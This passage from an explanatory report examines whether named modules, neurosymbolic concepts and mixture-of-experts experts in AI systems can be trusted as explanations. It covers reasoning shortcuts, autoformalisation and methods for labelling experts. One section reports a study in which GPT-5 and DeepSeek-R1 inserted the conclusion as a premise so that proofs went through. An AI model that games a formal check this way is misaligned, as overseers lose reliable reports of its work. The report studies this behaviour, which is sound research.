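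Relying on both features and labels matters when examples are scarce. Given four randomly chosen objects, a network that learned only from the features could work out the rest 91% of the time, but a network that also relies on labels must be trained on all eight. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network in this family never learns to use the features alone. Modules specialise fully only if the designer separates the inputs as well as the outputs, so that no module receives the irrelevant information.

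Their example from ordinary pictures is a module that should detect red. If many training pictures of red things contain a Ferrari logo, the module may learn to rely on the logo and later look for features of cars when it has to find a red ball. They also trained a larger, nonlinear network to read three handwritten digits and report both the separate digits and the whole number, as one of a thousand labels. Learning the thousand labels interfered with learning the digits unless the two tasks had separate layers.

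The theory's standard is strict. A module that takes 8/9 of its answer from the right source fails, just as one that takes half does, though an overseer might be content with 8/9. But the result explains why a name given to a module in advance is so unreliable. The designer has to know the structure of the task well enough to keep every other source from reaching the module, and Jarvis and colleagues leave open how to find that structure when nobody knows it.

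### Experts with assigned roles

Developers have since tried to train components to fill their assigned roles. Some MoE models that combine several kinds of data, such as a film's poster and its plot summary, have an expert for each role. A "uniqueness" expert should use information that only one source contains, a "redundancy" expert should use information that both contain, and a "synergy" expert should use information that appears only when the sources are combined. All the experts run, and routing weights determine how much each one counts. During training, the software replaces one source with random noise and penalises experts that respond wrongly. For instance, the output of the poster's uniqueness expert should change when noise replaces the poster, but not when it replaces the plot summary.

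Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether these roles lead to faithful explanations. An explanation here is a ranking of the input's features by their importance to the model's prediction. To test a ranking, the researchers remove features, which means replacing them with an average value, and record how far the score for the predicted answer falls:

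- Comprehensiveness is the fall after removing the top-ranked features. It should be large.
- Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything except the top-ranked features. It should be small.

Kim and colleagues averaged the results for the top 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 per cent of features and compared them with those for randomly chosen features. Suppose a model gives "comedy" a score of 90, which falls to 50 without the top-ranked features and to 85 without random ones. Comprehensiveness, the drop in score, is 40 for the top-ranked features and 5 for the random ones, a gap of 35. They calculated both gaps so that a higher number means a more faithful ranking.

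They suspected that experts with different roles were still producing similar internal vectors, so they added a training penalty for that similarity. They tested the roles and the penalty separately and together on a dataset of app screens.

| Training | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Roles only | 13.21 | 8.76 |
| Penalty only | 17.53 | 10.01 |
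| Roles and penalty | 29.05 | 16.17 |

Assigning roles alone gave lower scores than assigning none. Adding the penalty roughly doubled both the comprehensiveness gap and the sufficiency gap, while accuracy hardly changed. On hospital records, the penalty also raised the comprehensiveness gap from 3.31 to 8.83 and the sufficiency gap from 3.78 to 8.44. On films, the comprehensiveness gap rose from 20.37 to 24.70 and the sufficiency gap from 23.89 to 26.50. The penalty also raised the comprehensiveness gap from 20.24 to 28.97 in an ordinary MoE model whose experts had no roles, so the benefit does not depend on the role names.

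The exact size of these gains is uncertain. The researchers ran each main experiment three times, and the 29.05 has a standard deviation of 11.44. They also tried 18 settings for the penalty strength and chose the one that gave the largest comprehensiveness gap on validation data. They made the final measurements on separate test data, but the baseline had no comparable tuning.

More importantly, the removal tests measure how the whole model uses its input, not whether each expert fits its name. A ranking can pass them even if the "synergy" expert has nothing to do with synergy. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly with artificial data in which they knew the right role for each task. In the synergy task, for example, the answer could depend on whether two signals differ, which neither signal reveals alone. Without the penalty, the synergy expert received 16% of the routing weight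 on the synergy task, when an even split among the model's four experts would have given it 25%. The correct experts received 22%, 26% and 31% on the other three tasks. With the penalty, the correct experts' shares rose to between 27% and 42%, so most of the weight still went to experts whose names did not fit the task.

### Experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge

The most favourable evidence comes from a language model whose four experts per layer are modelled on networks in the human brain. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, copied each layer of a small existing model four times and assigned one copy each to language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. The router sends each token to only one expert per layer.

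The researchers first collected 3,055 worked answers to questions and had another language model, GPT-4o, assign each sentence to an expert. Each expert then trained on its own sentences, and the router learned to choose between the experts. Finally, the whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary examples that weren't labelled by expert. The experts kept their roles, although nothing in this last stage enforced them. In the finished model, the early layers mostly used the language expert, and later layers sent mathematics to the logic expert and emotional texts to the social expert.

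AlKhamissi and colleagues switched the experts off one at a time to see whether they did these jobs. On two mathematics tests, accuracy fell substantially without the logic expert and rose slightly without the social expert. The easier test, a set of word problems, is better evidence because the model solved only about 5% of the problems in the harder one. On the word problems, the version built on Meta's Llama solved 34.7% with all its experts and 39.0% without the one the researchers judged least relevant. That expert had been acting on some of the tokens and making the answers worse.

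The specialised models were also slightly more accurate. The Llama version averaged 36.3% across the tests, against 35.8% for a model without experts and 33.6% for one whose experts had received random sentences in the first stage. The ablations showed the same pattern in AlKhamissi and colleagues' 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, which adds three-billion-parameter models.

The division may have lasted partly because language models tend towards something like it anyway. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in models without assigned roles. Tasks relied on overlapping neurons in the models if they use the same brain network in people, and on different neurons otherwise. If this tendency helped the division last, assigning experts to less natural categories might work less well.

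Some of the experts' names fit better than others. Removing the language expert reduced scores on most tests to roughly the level of guessing, so its activity is little help in telling what kind of problem the model is solving. On a broad collection of reasoning tasks, removing the world-knowledge expert also significantly lowered scores on the social tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested the model with sets of contrasting sentences that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. The language and logic sets identified the right experts, but the social set did not. The researchers suggest that the social set was too small, with 10 pairs of items against 240 for language.

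*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) uses a stricter criterion for a large model whose experts have no assigned roles. Removing a group of experts must do at least three times as much damage to the group's own subject as to any other, and more damage than removing random experts. The language expert would fail that test because removing it damages almost everything. The logic expert fits its name best, at least on mathematics. For the social tasks, a log listing only the social expert would leave out another expert that the model needed.

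## Does a logical component make a hybrid system's answers explainable?

Programmers write the rules of a logic engine, and training doesn't change them. So unlike a neural module, a logic engine does what its name suggests. Neurosymbolic systems rely on this when they use rules to derive an answer from the symbols, or concepts, that a neural network outputs.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. From a dashcam picture, the network estimates a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. DeepProbLog, a widely studied system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, computes the probability of an answer $y$ for a picture $x$ as

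$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c\,\to\,y}p(c\mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts $c$ from which the rules derive $y$. If the two concepts are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. A reader can check this, and can also work out that without the red light it would fall to 0.2. The system never gives an answer that breaks the rules, and developers can reuse the concepts with different rules.

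But the derivation starts from the concepts, and the rules don't determine what the network's "red light" concept represents. The network usually learns its concepts from correct final answers alone, because labeling every concept in every picture takes a lot of work.

### Every answer right and every concept wrong

Suppose a system uses a network to read two handwritten bits, then applies the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

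| Bits in the picture | Bits the network reports | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the second picture, the system's explanation is that the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, so they differ and the answer is 1. The inference is valid and the answer is right, but both statements about the picture are false. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

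If the network processes both bits together, it could output any of four pairs for each of the four pictures, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. To get every answer right, it must output two equal bits for the first and last pictures and two different bits for the others. That leaves two choices per picture, or 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

If the network reads each bit separately in the same way, there are only four possible readings. Reading everything as 0, or everything as 1, makes every answer 0, so only the correct reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1 fit. One picture of a 0 labeled "0" then rules out the swap.

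The network that looks at both bits together needs more labels. A label for the pair 0, 0 settles only that pair and cuts the 16 readings to 8, so all four pairs need labels before one reading remains. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general count:

$$\prod_{y}|S_y|^{\,|S_y|-\nu_y}$$

Here $|S_y|$ is the number of concept combinations that lead to answer $y$, and $\nu_y$ is how many of them have labels. With three bits, the count is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 with no labels and falls to 1 only when all eight combinations have them.

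### Why training does not remove a shortcut

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines reasoning shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of $\log p(y\mid x)$ over the correct answers. Since $p(y\mid x)$ adds up every combination of concepts that leads to $y$, the network scores equally well whichever of them it predicts. The swapped reading of the bits already has the highest possible score, so further training on the same objective does not push the network towards the correct reading.

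They count the readings that fit a task as

$$\sum_{\alpha\in A}\ \prod_{g\in G}\mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\big]$$

where $g$ is the true combination of concepts in a training example, $\alpha(g)$ is the combination the network reports, and $\beta$ is the answer that the rules derive. The bracket equals 1 if the reported concepts give the right answer and 0 if they don't. Any total above 1 means that shortcuts exist. The total depends on four conditions:

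- The rules, $\beta$. If the answer is $2c_1+c_2$ for two bits, each answer from 0 to 3 comes from only one pair, and no shortcut is possible. If the answer is "$c_1$ or $c_2$", three pairs lead to 1 and the network can confuse them.
- The training data, $G$. Suppose the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read all four digits correctly.
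- The training objective, which sets the test inside the bracket. Developers can also require the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts. It then can't merge 0 and 1 into one concept, but it can still swap them.
- The network's design, which determines the set $A$ of readings it can learn. Reading the two bits separately cut that set from 256 to 4.

Complete data may not be enough. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on every combination of three bits, with the exclusive-or of all three as the answer, and kept 30 well-trained networks of each kind. All of them had learned shortcuts. On sums of two handwritten digits, again with every combination present, between 83% and 100% had. When the researchers made the networks read each bit or digit separately, none did. (With three bits the swap no longer works, because reversing all three also reverses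 the answer.)

### Digits and driving

Reading each digit separately was not enough when some combinations were missing from the training data. In one experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained a network on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. With these pairs, a network can confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right. For example, if it reads 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, it still gets 12. They also trained on sums and products of a few pairs of digits, and on real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The table gives DeepProbLog's $F_1$ scores, multiplied by 100.

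| Task | Answer score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Sums of a few pairs | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Products of the same pairs | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Sums and products together | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

A concept score of 0.1 is far worse than guessing, which would be right for about one digit in ten. The network had learned to tell the digits apart but assigned the wrong number to almost every one. On the same task, a second system, Logic Tensor Networks, scored 98.1 for its answers but 0.3 for its concepts.

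The driving result is harder to interpret. A network that learned the concepts directly from labels scored only 60.3, and the researchers found that some of the labels were poor, so 39.4 should be compared with about 60, not 100. The gap is still large, but an overseer who saw only the answers would miss it because the system with the worse concepts chose better actions.

This can happen when the network classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car stops for both, so "stop" is the right answer, but the explanation cites a red light that isn't there. The error becomes dangerous when developers reuse the concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps onto the road, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, and the rules correctly derive "go" from that input. Formal verification would not catch the error, because a proof that the car always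 stops for pedestrians covers only what the network classifies as pedestrians.

The number of possible shortcuts is also a poor predictor of how many a network will learn. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and checked 40,000 of their outputs. In 94 cases, a network misread a digit and still gave the right answer. All 94 were multiplications by zero, where the other digit doesn't affect the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, every shortcut occurred with 7 instead. There were none at the 48 answers where Xu's theory had ruled them out in advance, and none at twelve where a stricter version of the theory had still allowed ambiguity.

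Xu observed 9.4 such cases per training run, but random misreadings would have produced about 6.2, so most of them may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to be harmless. The rules alone were enough to predict where the concepts would be unreliable, which is the useful finding for an overseer.

### What the remedies cost

Developers can check a task for possible shortcuts before training. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as treating pedestrians and red lights the same way. Developers who find shortcuts have several remedies.

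Labelling the concepts is the most direct approach. In the driving experiment, it raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the answer score by 3. But in the worst case, developers have to label every combination of concepts. Xu points out that one of the 21 driving concepts follows from the others, which still leaves 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Large pretrained models could supply labels cheaply, but they sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

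A few well-chosen examples may be enough when each concept has a distinctive look. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that one labelled image per digit settles which reading is correct, as long as the network must match new images to these examples. This is harder for a concept like "obstacle", which can look like almost anything.

Training on several tasks at once removes readings that fit only one of them, as the jump from 37.6 to 99.8 in the table shows. But developers need answers for every task, and they have to choose the tasks well. Suppose a network is trained on the earlier sums, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and on whether the first digit is larger. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 still gets every answer right. Marconato and colleagues say in their 2026 introduction that asking for the products instead of the comparison would rule out every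 shortcut in this example, but a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 would still get both the sums and the products right.

When the ambiguity can't be removed, a system can at least report it. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems tend to be very confident even in concepts they have wrong. In a method called *bears*, developers train five to ten concept networks to interpret the concepts differently while still producing correct answers. One network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, while all of them label green lights the same way. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. This takes several times as much training and doesn't correct any concept, but it gives an overseer a reason to distrust "red light" and shows developers where labels would help most.

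Many systems also can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because they give a separate probability for each concept. For a picture of 1, 0 in the exclusive-or task, a network that accounted for the swap would give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of one half each. If it can only report 50% for each bit, it gives all four combinations a probability of one quarter, including "1, 1" and "0, 0", which lead to the wrong answer.

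Once someone notices a swap, they can easily repair it by exchanging the two names. But if the network has merged two concepts into one, renaming cannot separate them.

Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies. On the driving task, four have failed to remove every shortcut, and nobody has evaluated the other six. Marra and colleagues' case for interpretability depends on the symbols having the same meanings in the neural and symbolic parts, which they still count among the open challenges.

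### Language models that hand problems to a solver

In newer hybrid systems, a language model translates an English problem into logic or code, and a separate program called a solver works out the answer. Researchers call the translation autoformalisation. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), language models have made it feasible in many domains. The solver's derivation explains the answer to the translated problem, so it explains the answer to the original problem only if the translation is right.

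Small slips can change the answer. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which the solver treats as two unrelated relations. A model may also drop "for all" or invent a premise. *Sage* (2026) points out that a compiler, which checks whether a formula is well formed, can't detect a missing condition. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that some sentences have no single correct translation. "Everyone didn't reply" can mean that nobody replied or that only some people did.

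In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. The models translated each problem into Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check, and then tried to prove or disprove the conclusion. When a model did both steps in one pass and could choose its own answer, its answers of "true" or "false", rather than "uncertain", were right 94% to 98% of the time.

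The researchers also collected 124 wrong answers with valid proofs, including some from runs in which they had told the model which answer to prove. Another language model judged the translation faithful in 77% of the 124 cases. That percentage is hard to trust, because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer unless the premises contradict each other, the answer key is wrong or the judge missed an error. The researchers found examples of all three.

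They then split the work into two stages. The model first translated the problem, then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. The share of definite answers that were right fell to between 70% and 91%. GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 attempts, and more than half of these simply stated the conclusion. Comparing the two stages reveals the added premises, but it doesn't reveal the errors of DeepSeek-R1, which almost never changed the translation and made its errors in the first stage.

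In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a step that connects Tokyo with those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is the conclusion. The proof was valid and the answer was correct, but the derivation left out the only step that needed reasoning. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise. It then answered "uncertain" because it recognised that adding the conclusion was illegitimate.

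*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested translations of Texas traffic and wildlife laws. A language model translated each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. If they weren't, a language model decided which of the three translations had gone wrong, and the system redid that step and any that followed. The table gives the percentage of rules that passed.

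| Laws | Translator | No repair | Repair, translator finds the fault | Repair, Claude finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 | same |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 | same |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

These percentages don't measure how often the first translation was right. A rule can fail because of an error in a later translation, and it can pass if the first translation drops a condition and the later ones don't restore it. A separate language model compared the English versions and flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed. That check is unreliable on legal text, but it suggests that a solver misses a good number of mistranslations.

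### How far the logic narrows the search

A defender of hybrid systems can accept all of this and reply that the logical part still limits where an error can be. If a solver has checked every inference, a wrong answer must come from the concepts, the translation or the rules. In an ordinary neural network, the error could have arisen anywhere in the computation.

The Texas experiment supports this reply. When Claude replaced GPT-5.2 in finding the faulty step, the share of wildlife rules that passed rose from 78.9% to 94.7%, although GPT-5.2 still did all the translating and repairing. Errors were much easier to fix once their location was known. But the solver showed only that the two versions differed, and a language model had to work out why. GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic laws and 97% for wildlife laws, largely because its instructions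 said to check that step first. After Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction and repeated the first round of diagnoses, the figures were 9% and 16%.

The narrower search helps an overseer more when they can check what remains. In the medals problem, an overseer can find the fault by comparing one translated premise with one English sentence, without reading the proof. With the car, anyone who can see the dashcam picture can tell that there is no red light. The translations of the Texas laws are much harder to check, because their logical vocabulary has close to 200 terms and, according to Amrollahi and colleagues, checking them by hand is impractical at scale.

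## Do the experts in a language model specialise in anything a person can name?

Someone named the driving system's "red light" concept before training. For an ordinary MoE language model, researchers have to work out after training whether an expert does a task that a person would recognise.

The first reports disagreed about whether experts specialise by topic. In 2024, Mixtral's developers wrote that they saw no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" in their open model, which has eight experts per layer. The developers of two later open models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, reported that texts from different fields activated different experts. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) describes some preferences even in Mixtral, particularly on mathematics problems. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral is an exception because its experts probably started out as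 copies of one trained network.

Most of these studies counted how often the router chose each expert on texts sorted by subject. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, point out that this method counts every word of a mathematics problem as mathematics, even though much of the problem may be a story. It also counts an expert fully even when the router gave it a tiny weight. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model prefer either Hebrew or English, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model. These figures can mislead because they average the results for each expert number over all layers, although the same number refers to a different network in each layer.

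### Probes for single concepts

A neuron in an ordinary dense model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. Herbst and colleagues first asked whether neurons inside experts respond to fewer. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code and of LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas.

For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they behaved on the two halves:

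$$a_j=\big|\,\overline{h_j}(\text{concept present})-\overline{h_j}(\text{concept absent})\,\big|$$

Here $\overline{h_j}$ is neuron $j$'s average activity. They kept the top $k$ neurons, with $k$ between 1 and 64, and trained a simple classifier called a probe to detect the concept from those neurons alone. In MoE models, a single neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed several to do as well.

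The comparison favours MoE models by giving them more chances to produce a good probe. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best probe from any layer or, in an MoE model, from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its result is the best of 1,024 probes, while the result for a dense model with 16 layers is the best of 16.

Probes for experts are also noisier than probes for dense layers, because each uses only the tokens that the router sent to its expert. OLMoE's router selects 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert receives about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 156 for testing. A dense layer has 1,250 test tokens. If every probe were really right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the scores used to pick the best probe were also the ones reported, the best of 1,024 expert probes would score about 97% by luck, and the best of 16 dense-layer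 probes less than 92%. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this advantage.

Sparser models, which run a smaller fraction of their experts on each token, often have more experts and fewer tokens per expert. So luck may also contribute to the finding that sparser models have cleaner neurons. The filtering can also make the task easier. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" has an $F_1$ score of 0.95.

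These effects probably don't explain the whole gap. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token, and the difference was largest for single neurons, where dense models often did poorly. Still, a probe shows only that some expert contains a neuron for the concept. That expert could have one clean neuron for closing brackets and another for Spanish verbs, in which case it would have two functions.

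### Labels for whole experts

To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues found the passages in which each expert contributed most, measured by the length of its contribution vector, $g_i(x)\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$. A language model read the expert's top 20 passages and the words that its output made more likely, then wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model received the label and 20 new passages, and had to pick the ten in which the expert had been active.

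Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts in three models, and most labels scored above 0.8. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE promotes the closing brackets of LaTeX expressions. Another, in an early layer, helps to complete chemical words ending in "-amine" or "-ine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks and are neither specialists in a broad subject nor simple detectors of particular words. But a few come close to being subject specialists, such as one for patents and legal documents.

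They support this with a score for how far an expert departs from the rest of its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 groups of related words, and compared the groups that an expert promotes with the layer's average. In late layers the score was much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10, which they take as evidence of narrow tasks. But some of that increase is automatic. When two small groups merge into a larger one, differences between them disappear, and the score, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, can only fall or stay the same. Even a broad biology expert would therefore tend to score higher with finer groups. (The groups in the experiment were not exact subdivisions of each other, so the rule holds only approximately.)

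High label scores don't show that an expert affects the model's output. Herbst and colleagues therefore used the labels to write new test sentences, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested 30 experts from three layers of OLMoE, with 20 sentences per expert, and ranked each expert against the others in its layer by how strongly its output pushed the model towards the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight.

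Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE's router selects only eight experts. The others contribute nothing, so any selected expert that pushes towards the target at all is in the top eight. Ranking first is better evidence. On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the labelled expert 80% of the time. If that figure refers to the trigger word alone, it is unimpressive, since a randomly chosen expert would be left out 87.5% of the time.

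The test also measures attribution, an estimate of how much an expert's output directly raises the score of a word. Nobody removed the expert to see whether the model would still have chosen "room". Another expert might have raised the word's score in the same way, and later layers might have changed or cancelled the first expert's effect. Herbst and colleagues call the evidence causal, but in their impact statement they recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them with ablations.

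### Unrelated subjects in the same expert

Lasy and colleagues came to a different conclusion using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors in terms of features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. It first turns a vector $x$ into a long list $z$ that consists almost entirely of zeros, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

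$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{1}(x-b_1)+b_2\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{2}\,z+b_1$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. For OLMoE, the list has 32,768 entries, of which only 32 can be active for any token. Each entry is a feature. Because so few can be active at once, training tends to give each one a narrow meaning.

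Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues asked whether the topics that share an expert are related. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

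If an expert handled a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection and the clusters were the same size, the expected number of clusters would be

$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

The actual averages were 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. An expert's topics are therefore more alike than a random selection, but much too varied to belong to one subject. For example, one expert responded both to preprocessor directives in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

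The benchmark of one cluster is strict, because a real subject such as medicine could easily span several of the 50. But 16.6 is probably too high an estimate for chance, because real clusters differ in size and random features would repeatedly land in the large ones. The experts may therefore be closer to a random mixture than they appear.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why unrelated topics might share an expert. Herbs and C directives rarely occur together, so one expert can learn to handle both without much interference. The other reason is load balancing. If a training batch is mostly medical text, a router that has to spread tokens evenly can't send them all to a medical expert.

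### Why the same method scores 0.8 and 0.3

Lasy and colleagues also developed RouterInterp, a method for writing labels. It gives a language model examples of an expert's 45 most predictive features, including cases in which a feature was active but the router chose other experts, and the model combines them into one description. These descriptions scored an average of 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers applied Herbst and colleagues' method to OLMoE, it scored 0.31, lower than the 0.34 for a list of the tokens that each expert receives most often.

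Both groups used OLMoE and both report $F_1$ scores, but they set different tasks.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the expert active | 10, from its largest contributions | 15, with any token the expert received |
| Passages without it | 10, from the largest contributions of other experts | 85, in which the router never chose it |
| What counts as a match | A rough fit | A concrete pattern in context |
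| Score for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The balance of examples can greatly change a label's score, even when its accuracy on each kind of passage stays the same. Suppose a label correctly matches 80% of the passages in which the expert was active and wrongly matches 20% of the others. With ten passages of each kind, it makes eight correct matches and two wrong ones, and scores 0.80. With 15 active passages and 85 others, it makes 12 correct matches and 17 wrong ones, and scores 0.55.

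The choice of passages also matters, because a label based on an expert's largest contributions may fit other large contributions very well but miss most of its ordinary ones. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, Herbst and colleagues' method produced labels so narrow that they scored zero on the broader test.

The lower scores are a better guide to what someone reading a log can expect, because they will mostly see ordinary cases, and the proportion of 15 in 100 is close to the 12.5% of tokens that an average expert receives in both models. In one set of runs on gpt-oss-20b, when a RouterInterp description implied that the expert would be active, it was active 47% of the time. That is about three times the base rate of 15%, but the prediction was still wrong more often than right.

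### A Java expert and a mixed one

The most favourable recent evidence also comes from sparse autoencoders. Lasy and colleagues looked at features that predict the router's choice, whereas Zhuo and colleagues looked at what the chosen experts produce. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of an MoE layer, which is the sum of the experts' contributions. The activity of an active feature $i$ can then be split exactly among the experts:

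$$f_i(x)=\sum_{j\in T} g_j(x)\,\big(w_i\cdot E_j(x)\big)+b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of numbers the feature uses to read the output, and $b_i$ is a constant. In the worked example near the start, expert 2 contributed (0.15, 0.07) and expert 4 contributed (−0.27, 0.54). A feature that reads only the second coordinate gets 0.07 from expert 2 and 0.54 from expert 4. Expert 4 therefore supplies 89% of their combined contribution, although its routing weight is only 0.27.

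Zhuo and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 30, the highest of the eight routing weights averaged 0.23, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the total. They counted an expert as dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20% on average. In the three layers they examined, between 85% and 93% of about a million features had one or two dominant experts, and most pairs of experts shared almost no features.

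A language model then described the features that each expert dominated. For expert 50 in layer 30, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java programming, against 1.9% in a random sample from the other experts. The matching share was 78.6% for an expert in web pages, 78.1% for one in geometry, and 59.1% for one in arithmetic and polynomials. A language model also sorted all 128 experts into groups. It put 28 under computing, 20 under mathematics and reasoning, and 21 under the form of text, such as punctuation and document structure, rather than its subject.

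Not every expert had a single clear theme. Expert 72 dominated features about algorithms as well as features about exercise and health, the sort of mixture that Lasy and colleagues describe. The four percentages above come from experts whose themes the researchers had already recognised, so they don't show how common clear themes are.

The percentages also count features, and a rare feature counts as much as a common one. Expert 50 has separate features for details such as "ButterKnife Android imports", which few texts contain. So although 86.7% of its features concern Java, the share of its tokens that do may differ. For expert 72, the tokens with the most routing weight were words like "the", "and" and "of". Even after the researchers removed the most common words and reweighted the rest, the algorithm theme was barely visible, because one of its features was active only on the "<=" sign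 in a particular kind of search program. Someone reading the log would see that expert 72 ran on "<=" but couldn't tell why.

The two autoencoder studies don't necessarily conflict, because a router may choose an expert for many unrelated reasons while the expert's main effects fall within a narrower range. The models also differ, since Zhuo and colleagues tested only Qwen3 and Lasy and colleagues did not apply their stricter test to it. Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts has fewer topics to cover. Herbst and colleagues also found Qwen3's experts the easiest to label.

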